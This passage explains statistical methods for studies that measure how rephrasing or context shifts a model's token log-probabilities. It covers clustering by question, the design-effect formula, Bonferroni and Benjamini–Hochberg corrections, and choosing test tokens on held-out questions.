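The phrasings of one question are not independent evidence, because they share the same facts and the same answer. Suppose a study has 50 questions with 10 phrasings each, and the 500 shifts have a mean of 0.15 nats and a standard deviation of 1. Treating them as 500 independent results gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.24 nats, which seems to rule out zero. The correct standard error is larger by a factor of

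$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of phrasings per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between shifts for the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.3 and the interval becomes −0.06 to 0.36 nats. The 500 results contain about as much information as 91 independent ones. A simple way to allow for this is to average the shifts within each question and compute the interval from the 50 averages. Statisticians call this clustering by item. If several questions come from one document, the document should be the cluster instead.

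Testing many tokens also creates a risk of false positives. Twenty alternatives at each of 50 positions make 1,000 tokens. If the context had no effect and a researcher tested each token at the usual 5% level, about 50 would appear to have changed significantly. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a token would need a p-value below 0.00005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the tokens it flags.

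It is often better to choose the answer tokens before collecting data. When nobody knows in advance which tokens matter, the researcher can search for them in half of the questions and test them on the other half. The shifts in the second half will usually be smaller, because the search tends to pick tokens whose shifts noise had enlarged.
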